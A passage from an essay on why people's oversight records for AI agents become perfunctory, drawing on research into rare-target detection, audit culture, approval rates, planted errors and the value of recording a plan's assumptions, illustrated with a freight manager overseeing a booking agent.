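Users of Claude Code already reject many plans, and the experiment suggests that one direct question about a plan's assumptions helps somewhat. But the participants were looking for assumptions in the AI's plan, and the tasks were low-stakes writing assignments, so the experiment doesn't show that people can find their own false premises. For the freight manager, the agent could show its proposed bookings and ask, "What would have to be true for this to be a safe use of your money?" The agent should probably ask her only that one question, and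 it should ask before showing her its own list of premises.

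## Why records become perfunctory, and how to tell

A well-placed question may make the freight manager think the first time. By the tenth record she could be typing the same answer out of habit, and the firm would still see ten completed forms. The earlier cases suggest several reasons why people stop looking at what they sign, though none fits every case.

### Six causes compared

The entries in this table are rough judgements.

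| | How often people face it | How often they should object | Cost of objecting | Can they judge the content? | Who uses it later | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist | Every operation | Very rarely | A delay in front of colleagues | Mostly | The team, within minutes | The patient |
| "Take 5" card | Daily | Rarely | Stopping the job | Yes, once on site | Accident investigators | The firm and the worker, as cover |
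| Terms of service | Every new service | Rarely | Losing the service | Hardly | The company, in a dispute | The company |
| Malware warning | Seldom | Nearly always | Little | Yes, it names the danger | Nobody | The user |
| Ariane's unprotected variables | Once | Rarely | Computing time | Yes, for the old rocket | Nobody before the crash | The project |
| Nimrod safety case | Once | Often | Repairs or a grounded fleet | Yes, if they read it | Hardly anyone | The regulator |
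| Living will | Once or twice in a lifetime | Hard to say | Little | Poorly | Doctors, if it reaches them | The patient |
| Coding agent's permission prompt | Many times a session | Rarely | A delay | Sometimes | Nobody | The user |

Records can become perfunctory even when there are few of them. The people responsible for the Nimrod had only one safety case to examine and still neglected it. Frequency, the usual explanation, probably does make the problem worse, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

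A more common cause is that people rarely have a reason to object. This depends on the share of requests that deserve a refusal, not on how common the danger is in the world. Infected websites are rare, but malware warnings are seldom false, so users have good reason to heed them. A coding agent that asks about every command encourages users to approve without checking, because approval is nearly always the right answer. The Nimrod is an exception here too, because 40% of its hazards were still open.

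In most of the perfunctory cases, people also lose something by objecting. The living will is an exception. Nobody loses anything by crossing out a line, but the document often fails because the writer can't judge a treatment she has never had. People can also lose the ability to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills that oversight needs. It draws on Bainbridge's 1983 observation, the "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Still, a manager who hasn't booked a carrier herself for two years would plausibly be worse at spotting a false premise about carriers.

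Surgical teams do better than we would expect from most of these causes. They use the checklist at every operation, seldom find anything wrong and delay everyone if they object, yet video recordings showed that they completed about half of the items. One likely reason is that a colleague hears each answer and acts on it within minutes.

Serving an auditor seems to explain the cards and the Nimrod fairly well, but not permission prompts, which users answer for their own protection and still approve carelessly.

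Eight hand-picked cases can't show how much each cause contributes, particularly since several usually occur together. The main threat to the freight record is probably that failures are rare. The manager would confirm the record only a few times a year, she understands insurance, and the agent uses what she writes, but her premises will nearly always be true.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that there was nothing to find when tools were rare. Habituation can't easily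 explain this, because people habituate to a repeated sight, and these pictures kept changing.

According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, later researchers have found the effect with baggage images, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. It may become severe when targets are extremely rare. In a study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, people playing a game searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. But the players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

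Experts seem to be affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

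The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that flagging a healthy woman would not send her for further tests, which may have made them more willing to flag a doubtful image. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, but it doesn't fully address the different consequences of a false alarm.

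A reviewer can miss more targets because she has become worse at seeing them or because she has become less willing to report them. Researchers separate the two with a pair of measures. Let H be the share of targets she reports, F the share of clean cases she wrongly reports, and z the function that converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

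A higher d′ means a person is better at telling targets from clean cases, and a higher c means she needs more evidence before she reports anything. In the mammogram study, the false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. The study's overall rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.3 in the laboratory, compared with a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about 0.2 in the clinic. By this rough calculation, the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic and somewhat worse at recognising it.

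Most studies find only the reluctance to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there" (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that researchers published striking results more readily, so the true average is probably lower. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

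Reluctance is often sensible, since a person who rarely finds problems should doubt that she has just found one. But she should also consider how much a missed problem would cost. If checking an assumption about insurance takes $50 of a manager's time and an uninsured loss would cost $40,000, the check is worthwhile when it has more than a 1 in 800 chance of preventing the loss. A manager who decides whether to check based on how often she has found something wrong will stop long before the risk is that low.

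Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every decision whether they had been right, probably because they were mostly told that there was nothing to find. The manager gets similar confirmation whenever a container arrives safely. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people have instead begun to count doubtful cases as targets.

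Reading a list of premises is a different task from searching a picture, so it isn't certain how far any of this applies. Rarity also can't explain every missed error, since the physicians who checked AI-written replies to patients missed most of the errors even though errors were fairly common. The cause of the effect is also in dispute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute it to drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help the manager more than changing what she reviews.

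### When the paper counts for more than the work

A conscientious reviewer can become careless because problems are rare. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explains how an organisation can encourage carelessness without meaning to. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) argues that organisations increasingly formalise what they do so that others can audit it.

An auditor who visits the freight firm can't observe how carefully each manager thought about the premises, but she can check that every agent has a signed and dated record. The firm soon learns that she objects to missing signatures but not to thoughtless ones. A manager who spends an hour on the phone to the insurer and writes nothing down looks worse than one who signs in ten seconds. The firm therefore puts its effort into signatures, and its next audit goes better even though nobody has checked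 more policies. Power argues that audits impose their own values on audited organisations in this way, often with harmful side effects, and he questions how much assurance they produce.

On this account, records can become perfunctory even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. The account fits the building workers who filled in cards to protect themselves, and the auditors of military safety cases who checked the process and ignored the argument.

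Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, tries to explain why audit practices keep growing when so many people complain about them. He focuses on the audit trail, the series of documents that lets somebody reconstruct later what happened, and argues that producing it disposes people to produce more of it. A manager who has had to prove that she checked the insurance may start to plan her next check around the proof. AI agents could speed this up, because software can log every approval with a name and a time with almost no effort.

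In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses three weaknesses that critics found in his original book. The book concentrated on Britain, offered no mechanism (the gap that the 2021 article tries to fill), and tended to pick cases where auditing had already had the effects he described. Maltby's *There is no such thing as an audit society* (2007) rejected the whole idea. The choice of cases seems the most serious problem, because someone who studies only organisations where paperwork displaced work can't tell how often that happens. The Nimrod example is open to the same objection, since Haddon-Cave examined the aircraft's safety case only because it had burned.

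Power himself holds that auditing can add value. The children's hospital that raised adherence to its surgical checklist also recorded more "good catches", which suggests that measuring a check doesn't have to make it perfunctory. Much depends on whether people can produce what the auditor measures without doing the work.

### What an approval rate can't show

Approval rates are the easiest figure to collect, but they are not very informative. Suppose two managers each receive 1,000 booking requests, 20 of which rest on a false premise. One reads everything but makes a few mistakes, while the other reads nothing and refuses 30 at random to look attentive.

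| | Reads everything | Reads nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 18 of 20 | About 1 of 20 |
| Good requests refused | 10 of 980 | About 29 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.0% |

Both rates are close to the 97% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's permission prompts. In general, if b is the share of bad requests, f the share of good requests that the manager wrongly refuses, and m the share of bad requests that she misses, then

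approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + bm

If 2% of requests are bad, a manager who goes from catching every bad request to missing them all raises her approval rate by only two percentage points. A small change in how often she refuses good requests would hide that increase. To detect that she has stopped catching bad requests, the firm has to know which requests were bad.

### Tests that need only a log

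Reading time can show that a manager didn't read a record, but not that she read it carefully. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word record takes two minutes, so a manager who confirms it in five seconds hasn't read it. If the record stays open for ten minutes, she may have been away from the screen. Time is a poor guide even when people are clearly at the screen, since Yan's participants with standing rules took no less time over each prompt and still approved more of the overreach.

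The edit rate is the share of drafts that the manager changes before she confirms them. Edits don't prove that she found the errors, since physicians edited some of the AI-written replies and still left the dangerous sentence in. A lack of edits may only mean that the drafts were good, so the firm needs an independent estimate of how many drafts contain mistakes to interpret it. If a specialist checks a sample and finds an error in one draft in ten, a manager who has confirmed 50 drafts unchanged has probably let about five errors through.

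A firm could also count how many assumptions raise an alarm. If each assumption has a 1% chance of failing in any quarter, a record with three of them will raise no alarm in about 97% of quarters, even if every tripwire works. Across 500 assumptions and a full year, the firm should expect about 20 failures, so a year without alarms would suggest that the tripwires are broken or set on the wrong things. To test a single record, somebody can send the agent a mock notice from the insurer and see whether it stops. This tests the tripwire, but not whether the manager would respond sensibly to the alarm.

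A colleague could test the manager's recall by asking her, a day after she confirms the record, what would make the agent stop booking. If she can't name any of the three premises, she probably gave them little thought, though people also forget things they read carefully. A good answer doesn't show that she checked whether the premises were true, or that she will act on them. The students in the phone experiment knew which permissions to reject and still allowed many of them.

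### Copied text

Repeated text is sometimes evidence of neglect. If the records for the manager of vaccine shipments and the manager of machine parts list the same three premises, word for word, somebody probably pasted them in. But one manager's record may stay the same from one quarter to the next because her circumstances haven't changed.

A small change in repeated text can reveal a lot, as company reports show. American public companies file an annual report called a 10-K, and many reuse most of the previous year's wording. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared successive filings from 1995 to 2014 and found that companies that changed their text tended to have worse news later, including lower profits and more bankruptcies. Buying shares in companies that had changed little and betting against those that had changed a lot would have earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a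 month, after adjustment for the usual risks. The same strategy based only on the risk factors section would have earned up to 1.88% a month.

The medical company Baxter is the main example. Its 2008 report warned that one of its infusion pumps might require additional charges. The 2009 report, filed in February 2010, changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't react. About two months later, the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

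Cohen and colleagues found the same lack of reaction on filing day across the whole market, and concluded that investors weren't paying attention to the changes. They suggest this is partly because the reports show last year's figures beside this year's in the financial tables but don't do the same for the text. The reports also grew about sixfold in length over the period.

The companies' repeated text was therefore useful to anyone who compared the versions, because it made the changes stand out, but people read the filings perfunctorily. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, which the researchers attribute partly to shareholders suing companies that leave out bad news. Managers at the freight firm face no such lawsuits and might leave an outdated sentence in place, so an unchanged record is less reassuring there than an unchanged 10-K. The firm could compare each record with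 events it already knows about. If the insurer renewed the policy in the seventh week and the insurance row still has its original wording in the twelfth, nobody has updated it.

### Planting errors on purpose

None of these tests directly measures whether a reviewer would catch a false premise. The firm has to give her one to find out, and airports already do something similar. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software then displays a message that it was a test and adds the result to her record. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work.

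Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the planted threat images. That detection rate is much better evidence of attention than any approval rate, but it applies to real threats only if the planted ones look real. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After correcting for how they had picked the images, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray and only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners may notice fewer flaws on a busy shift than in a study that asks them to look, but some have clearly learned to recognise the planted images.

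Planted targets might also keep people alert, since they make targets less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls and found that planted Ts helped them find the real ones. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted letters were of one kind, students got better at finding only that letter. A manager who keeps meeting planted errors about insurance may therefore get better at catching insurance errors without getting better at noticing other problems, such as a port that is about to close.

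Another laboratory study was less favourable. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added planted targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read every image. In their more realistic experiment, people who saw planted targets found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in telling images with targets from those without. Only 13 observers tried both methods, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Planting errors has better support as a way to measure attention than as a way to improve it.

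Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could make planted mammograms part of routine quality checks. A firm with many AI agents could do the same with assumption records. Occasionally the agent's draft would contain a false premise, such as that the insurance covers every carrier. The software would have to keep the agent from acting on that premise, and would reveal it as soon as the manager had confirmed or corrected the draft. Some of the planted errors should be missing rows, because reviewers find omissions especially hard to notice, and the topics should vary. The firm should tell managers in advance that it plants errors, as Chen and Howe told their participants. Otherwise, the first one a manager discovers may destroy her trust in every draft. If the firm punishes low scores, managers will have a reason to learn what a planted error looks like, and the score would become another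 figure they can improve without checking anything.

A few planted errors are enough to show that a manager isn't checking records at all, because one who normally catches 90% of them would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times. Measuring how well she checks takes many more. If she catches 18 out of 20, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The freight manager might confirm four records a year, so the firm would need to pool her results with those of her whole department.

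## When an assumption is worth recording

The freight manager writes only four records a year, so she won't learn from experience which rows deserve her time. She has to judge that as she writes them, and she might first ask whether anyone has shown that recording assumptions is worth the effort. The closest evidence comes from software engineering. Programmers constantly make assumptions about data, machines and users, and their programs can fail when those assumptions are wrong.

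### What software teams found

Yang, Liang and Avgeriou asked 112 practitioners in China about the assumptions behind a system's overall design (*A survey on software architectural assumptions*, 2016). The practitioners thought these assumptions important, but few recorded them, mainly because they lacked methods and tools. Little seems to have changed since. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), most of the machine-learning practitioners said their usual way of working seldom gave them a chance to look for assumptions, so they dealt with assumptions as problems came up. A couple mentioned dedicated "assumptions trackers".

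In *An industrial case study on an architectural assumption documentation framework*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2017) also tested a method of their own, a set of four templates, at two companies in different countries. Software architects understood the method after a half-day workshop. The template that tracks how an assumption changes took them the least time, followed by the ones for its details and its relationships. The method helped people spot risks and understand assumptions that others had written down.

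*Evaluation of a process for architectural assumption management in software development* (Yang, Liang and Avgeriou, 2018) reports a test of a process with four activities, which are making assumptions, describing them, evaluating them and maintaining the list. Eighty-eight first-year master's students and five practitioners from five companies took part. The students found the effort moderate, and spent more time making and evaluating assumptions than describing and maintaining them. The practitioners named evaluation as the most time-consuming activity, and most people in both groups thought it helped the most in finding and reducing invalid assumptions. If they are right, a firm that fills in the log but skips evaluation to save time gives up the most useful step.

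These results are too limited to support a calculation. "Moderate" effort can't be converted into hours, and people who say a process helped them may be wrong. Nearly all the participants in the 2018 study were students, who didn't have to live with their assumptions for years.

*Assumptions Management in Software Development* (Lewis, Mahatham and Wrage, 2004) describes an older trial in which developers wrote their assumptions into the program code as they worked and discussed them at weekly meetings. One developer had assumed that no two assumptions would share both a type and a description. The reviewers rejected this because programmers often copy and paste code, which would produce duplicates. Most of the invalid assumptions were misreadings of what the customer wanted. The developers felt they were doing little extra work ("It's just like writing comments"). But the people reporting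 this success had designed the recording tool, and their only project was building that tool.

There is one small study of how many hours it takes to record assumptions. *Managing assumptions during agile development* (Ostacchini and Wermelinger, 2009) describes a three-month trial in a small team that wrote software for an engineering consultancy. Ostacchini, who managed the team, searched its documents once a week for assumptions that were new, changing or false. This took him over three hours a week at first and under two by the end. He recorded 50 assumptions, including 17 that he found had failed in the three months before the trial.

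During the trial another 16 assumptions failed. Fourteen of those had not been on his list, so it could have warned him of only two. He spent roughly 30 hours on the whole exercise. Comparing those hours with two possible warnings is a little unfair, because the list started empty and could hardly have warned him of anything in the first weeks. Failures of unlisted assumptions did become less frequent as the trial went on, but there were only about five a month, so the decline could easily be chance. Failures that did serious harm did not become less frequent. Ostacchini's team then gave up the practice, partly because he had no clear evidence of a benefit to show them.

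Recording every assumption isn't an option either. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks*, searched the comments in nine widely used machine-learning toolkits for "assume" and related words. They found 3,084 stated assumptions, 1,460 of them in TensorFlow. Collecting such statements is becoming easier, which makes choosing the ones to watch the harder part. Yang, Liang and Ma (2024), in *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions*, trained a small language model to recognise assumptions in developers' discussions. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means that it found every assumption and raised no false ones.

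### A rule for one row

Recording an assumption is worthwhile if

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the assumption fails while the grant of authority lasts, and L is the loss that a timely correction would avoid. d is how much the record raises the chance that somebody corrects the problem in time, and c is the burden of writing the row, keeping it up to date and dealing with its false alarms.

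The freight firm's figures below are all invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the insurer stops covering unlisted carriers during the three months. If nobody notices, the agent sends four containers uninsured. Each is worth $40,000 and has a 5% chance of being lost, so the expected loss is $2,000 per container. A listed carrier would have cost $1,000 more per container, so using one would have saved a net $1,000 on each, and L is $4,000 for all four. A record raises the chance that someone notices in time from 10% to 70%, so d is 0.60. The row is worth 0.10 × 0.60 × $4,000, or $240. If it costs $40, the manager should write it.

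She can also use the rule to work out how likely the failure must be for the row to be worth recording. Its probability, q, must be greater than c ÷ (d × L), which is 1 in 60. It is much easier to judge whether an insurer has more than a 1 in 60 chance of changing its terms at a renewal than to estimate the exact chance.

A value of 70% for d may be too high, because the tripwire has to go off and the manager then has to respond sensibly, and Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The value can even be negative if finance stops checking carriers because it has seen the manager's signature.

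False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose the tripwire catches 90% of failures but has a 30% chance of going off during the three months even if nothing is wrong. If the premise has a 10% chance of failing, one alarm in four is real, but if the chance is 1%, only about one in 34 is. The manager will then reasonably stop taking the alarms seriously. A premise that seldom fails therefore needs a more precise tripwire, such as a comparison with the insurer's own list of carriers.

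Upkeep is also easy to underestimate. *Architectural assumptions and their management in industry* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2017), a study of 24 software architects, found that an assumption can become invalid during a project, or an invalid one can become valid. So someone has to recheck even the rows that an earlier review crossed out.

### The sixth row

The rule applies to each row separately. But each added row leaves the manager with less attention for the others, so a row can satisfy the rule and still make the record worse.

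Suppose she has five rows, each with an expected loss (q × L) of $400 and a d of 0.60. She is considering a sixth with an expected loss of $100. Keeping it would cost $5, and reading and answering six rows instead of five would lower d to 0.57 for all six.

| | Five rows | Six rows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at stake | $2,000 | $2,100 |
| Added chance of timely correction (d) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
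| Expected loss avoided | $1,200 | $1,197 |
| Cost of the sixth row | | $5 |
| Net benefit | $1,200 | $1,192 |

The sixth row gains $57, but she loses $60 on the other five and pays $5 to keep it, so she should leave it out. Judged alone it looked like a bargain, at $57 for $5. In general, if S is the expected loss covered by the existing rows and d falls from d₁ to d₂, a new row is worth adding only if

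q × L × d₂ − (d₁ − d₂) × S > c

With these figures the sixth row would need an expected loss of at least $114.

Suppose the manager keeps adding rows, and each one has an expected loss of $400 and lowers d by another 0.03. The loss avoided rises to $1,872 at 12 rows and then falls. At 20 rows it is back to $1,200, so she has written 15 more rows and is no safer than she was with five. At 25 rows she is so distracted that the record avoids no loss.

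Nobody seems to have measured how fast attention falls as an assumption record gets longer, and the decline probably isn't linear. It also depends on who does the checking. An agent can compare 500 rows with the insurer's website without losing attention. The manager uses her attention when she confirms the record and when she answers an alarm, so a row that the agent checks by itself and that rarely raises a false alarm takes little of her attention away from the other rows.

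### Answers that would change nothing

The rule applies an idea from *Information Value Theory* (1966), in which the decision analyst Ronald Howard showed how to put a price on information before getting it. The most anyone should pay for an answer is the best expected result for each possible answer, averaged over those answers, minus the best expected result without asking.

For one container, the agent can use an unlisted carrier for $3,200 or a listed one for $4,200. It estimates a 10% chance that the insurance no longer covers unlisted carriers. If it doesn't ask, it should book the unlisted carrier, at an expected cost of $3,400 ($3,200 plus a 10% chance of a further $2,000). If it asks finance first, it books the unlisted carrier nine times out of ten and the listed one otherwise, for an average of $3,300. Asking saves $100 on average, so the agent should ask if the interruption costs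 the firm less than that.

If the listed carrier charged $6,000 instead, the unlisted one would have a lower expected cost even without insurance, at $5,200. A firm that cares only about average cost would then use the unlisted carrier whatever finance said. Finance's answer couldn't change the decision, although the insurance would be just as uncertain as before. An uncertain assumption therefore belongs in the record only if the decision depends on it.

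Howard's theory also implies that free information can't hurt an ideal decision maker with unlimited attention, who can always ignore it. But the freight manager has to read the sixth row before ignoring it, so including it can hurt.

Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why contracts have gaps. Ronald Dye's *Costly Contract Contingencies* (1985) modelled parties who pay for each contingency they write into a contract, so they sensibly leave some out. In Jean Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009), the main constraint is the effort of thinking. The parties know that their standard contract may not suit the situation, and they choose how hard to look for problems. Tirole found that they can look too hard. A buyer may study remote possibilities mainly to stop the seller from exploiting a gap later, which protects the buyer but does little for the two of them together.

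The manager may face such an opponent in her own firm, though not in her software agent. If a container is lost, she will want to point to a row that mentioned the risk. Each extra row protects her from blame and takes her almost no effort, but the firm suffers because the other rows get less attention. The Australian building workers filled in their cards for much the same reason. She may therefore write too many rows even if she has never heard of the rule.

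### REVOIR, an assistant that prices its questions

An AI assistant can make this kind of calculation each time it is unsure what someone wants. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built one called REVOIR. Given an ambiguous request, it uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean and to score how likely each is. It then drafts possible questions, simulates how a user with each meaning would answer, and estimates how much better its response would be afterwards. It asks the best question only if

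value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer > value of acting now

The user may see the assistant's response and correct it, which adds to the value of acting now. Earlier systems mostly did not account for this. If a correction takes little effort and gives the assistant as much information as an answer to a question would, the assistant may as well act without asking.

The researchers tested this on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film with several versions. Another language model played the user. The assistant's first answer was final in one version of the test, and the user could correct it in the other. REVOIR also had a word allowance for each message and penalized only messages that exceeded it. The table gives averages per conversation for the smallest model tested.

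| Words allowed per message (assistant / user) | Questions when the answer is final | Questions when the user can correct | Corrections | Questions and corrections together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 3.07 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |

When users could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions and gave slightly better answers. It often estimated that asking first would be no better than acting and then being corrected. It still asked some questions, though, and with the smallest allowance the user had to step in slightly more often overall. A simpler assistant, which asked until it was sufficiently sure what the user meant, asked more questions when users could correct it (9.9, up from 3.9), and its answers were worse than REVOIR's both with and without corrections.

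In a second test, an assistant cooked meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, nearly as many as an assistant that always asked, and it asked only an eleventh as many questions. Most of the other assistant's questions were evidently about things that made little difference to the meal.

These results are encouraging for having agents ask less, but the freight agent should be more cautious about relying on corrections. The simulated user had access to the intended meaning and checked every answer against it. The freight manager would see nothing to correct in the uninsured booking, and she may not learn about the insurance until the container is at sea.

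Even people who know what they want don't always correct a wrong answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read some of the conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. In 10 of 89 cases, they accepted an answer the simulated user had rejected. Six of these answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the readers had been told to keep in mind. A system that relies on users to correct it would have treated their silence as approval.

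REVOIR also doesn't account for dilution, the loss of attention as questions accumulate. It applies no penalty to a question within the word allowance, whether it is the first or the ninth, even though a user may have stopped reading properly by the ninth. The researchers tested users who sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR performed well. But those users gave useless answers at random, rather than becoming more careless with each question.

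### Premises that nobody thought of

REVOIR can only estimate the value of questions about meanings it has proposed, and in the test with factual questions it considered five at a time. Similarly, the manager can estimate q for the port and the customer, but not for a premise that has never occurred to her, so the rule can't help her decide whether to record it. Judging by Ostacchini's 14 unlisted failures out of 16, such premises could cause most of the problems.

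She can still estimate roughly whether looking is worth the cost. Suppose half an hour with a colleague from finance costs the firm $60, and recording a premise like the one about insurance is worth $200 after costs. The conversation is worth having if such conversations turn up a premise like that more than three times in ten. She doesn't know that rate when she starts, but a firm with dozens of agents could measure it. Ostacchini and Wermelinger suggest a cheaper way to start, which is to use a checklist of typical assumptions. They drew one up from the 50 they had recorded.

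Even for premises she has thought of, her estimate of q may be unreliable. Ostacchini asked two colleagues to rate his assumptions for stability (how unlikely each was to fail) without seeing his own ratings. The ratings of a developer who worked with him every day matched his almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95), while the department manager's barely correlated with his (−0.13). The developer may have agreed only because the two men shared the same view of their projects, right or wrong. But someone remote from the daily work was clearly judging something else, so the freight manager should probably get her estimate for the insurance from whoever deals with the insurer.

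A manager should also be wary of dropping rows because they seem safe. In the same trial, the assumptions that had seemed more stable tended to do more harm when they failed. This is only a hint, because there were just 33 failures, Ostacchini rated the harm himself, and he often filled in the stability rating after the event. But it makes sense, because people build more on a premise they trust and prepare less for its failure. If q tends to be low where L is high, a manager who sorts her premises by likelihood alone will drop some of those whose failure would do the most harm. She would do better to sort them by q × L, or to ask which failure would harm her most.

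### Losses without a limit

L causes the opposite problem, because for some premises it has no obvious upper limit. The second manager's agent ships vaccines, and a spoiled batch could harm patients. If she puts that loss at $1 billion, a failure with a one in a million chance has an expected loss of $1,000, more than twice that of the insurance row. Nobody can tell a one in a million chance from one in a hundred million, yet the row's place on the list depends on which it is. She can also keep thinking of new disasters to add. Adding ten such rows to the original five would halve d, at the rate of decline assumed earlier, so she would be half as likely to catch the failures that really happen.

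She could cap L at what the firm itself can lose, which would keep the arithmetic manageable. But the cap would leave out the patients, who can lose far more than the firm will ever pay, so it would be a poor reason to strike out a row.

For losses of this size, the better comparison is often between recording the premise and no longer depending on it. The firm can forbid the agent to use unlisted carriers, so that nobody has to notice a change in the insurance, but four containers then cost up to $4,000 more. The ban isn't worth that for the machine parts, because the record leaves an expected loss from unnoticed changes of only $120, plus $40 for the row. If each container holds vaccines worth $1 million, the same record leaves an expected loss of about $5,900, not counting any harm to patients. The ban is then cheaper, and it works even if the manager never reads the alarms.

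## How much detail for which stakes

A ban on unlisted carriers deals with one premise, but the vaccine shipments depend on many others, including the premise that every port on the route can keep a container cold. The firm can't cover them all with bans or work out the value of every row before every grant, so it needs a general policy on how much its managers must write. Engineers, military planners and programmers have faced similar problems and settled on very different amounts.

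### Watching the safeguards too

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who has also questioned safety cases, gives the most demanding answer. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she argues that engineers should document the assumptions a system's safety depends on and keep checking them while the system runs.

Her procedure starts from an accident that the engineers want to prevent. They state a condition that must hold to prevent it, identify the people and devices that enforce that condition, and ask how each might stop doing so. The answers reveal the design's assumptions. The engineers then strengthen the design where they can and prepare a response in case an assumption still fails. Finally, they choose "leading indicators", which are signs that an assumption has failed or is weakening. For each indicator, they write down the assumption,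 how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it no longer holds.

One of her examples comes from NASA, which set up an independent authority to approve technical decisions after it lost the space shuttle Columbia. The authority's value depends on engineers using it, and they may start to work around it if approvals take too long. The indicator is therefore approval time. Someone is responsible for collecting the figures, and a significant rise leads to a review of the causes.

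The freight record has no row like this, because all three of its premises are about the outside world. Leveson's procedure would add a premise about the firm itself, such as "finance tells the agent about policy changes before its next booking". That premise failed in the seventh week. The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, had similar causes. The designers of the collision-warning system assumed that airlines trained pilots to follow its instructions even when a ground controller contradicted them. At the airline involved, that assumption had long been false, and apparently nobody had the job of checking it.

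Leveson would also keep any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, even if failure seems unlikely. She cites the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787, where engineers had assumed one failure in 10 million flight hours. Two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, a rate nearly 400 times higher. She accepts that plausibility is partly a stand-in for likelihood, and she would ignore the chance of a meteorite hitting an aircraft. But she thinks people make smaller errors when they don't have to supply a number.

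For the freight manager, this test lets in too much, because a strike, a cyberattack on the port or a war could all plausibly happen within three months. Leveson replies that occasional checks take little effort and that a structured list can be shorter than the alternative. An early version of her method found 250 risks in NASA's new authority, most of which needed no continual assessment. The shuttle programme, by comparison, had been collecting 600 measurements a month that didn't help to predict the loss of Columbia. At a water treatment plant, a related method produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new. The staff adopted 14, and nobody knows whether any of the other 29 were valuable. Leveson describes part of her evidence as anecdotal. Her argument about likelihood is stronger, at least for disasters, where an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 400 can lead to deaths.

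### The premises that carry a plan

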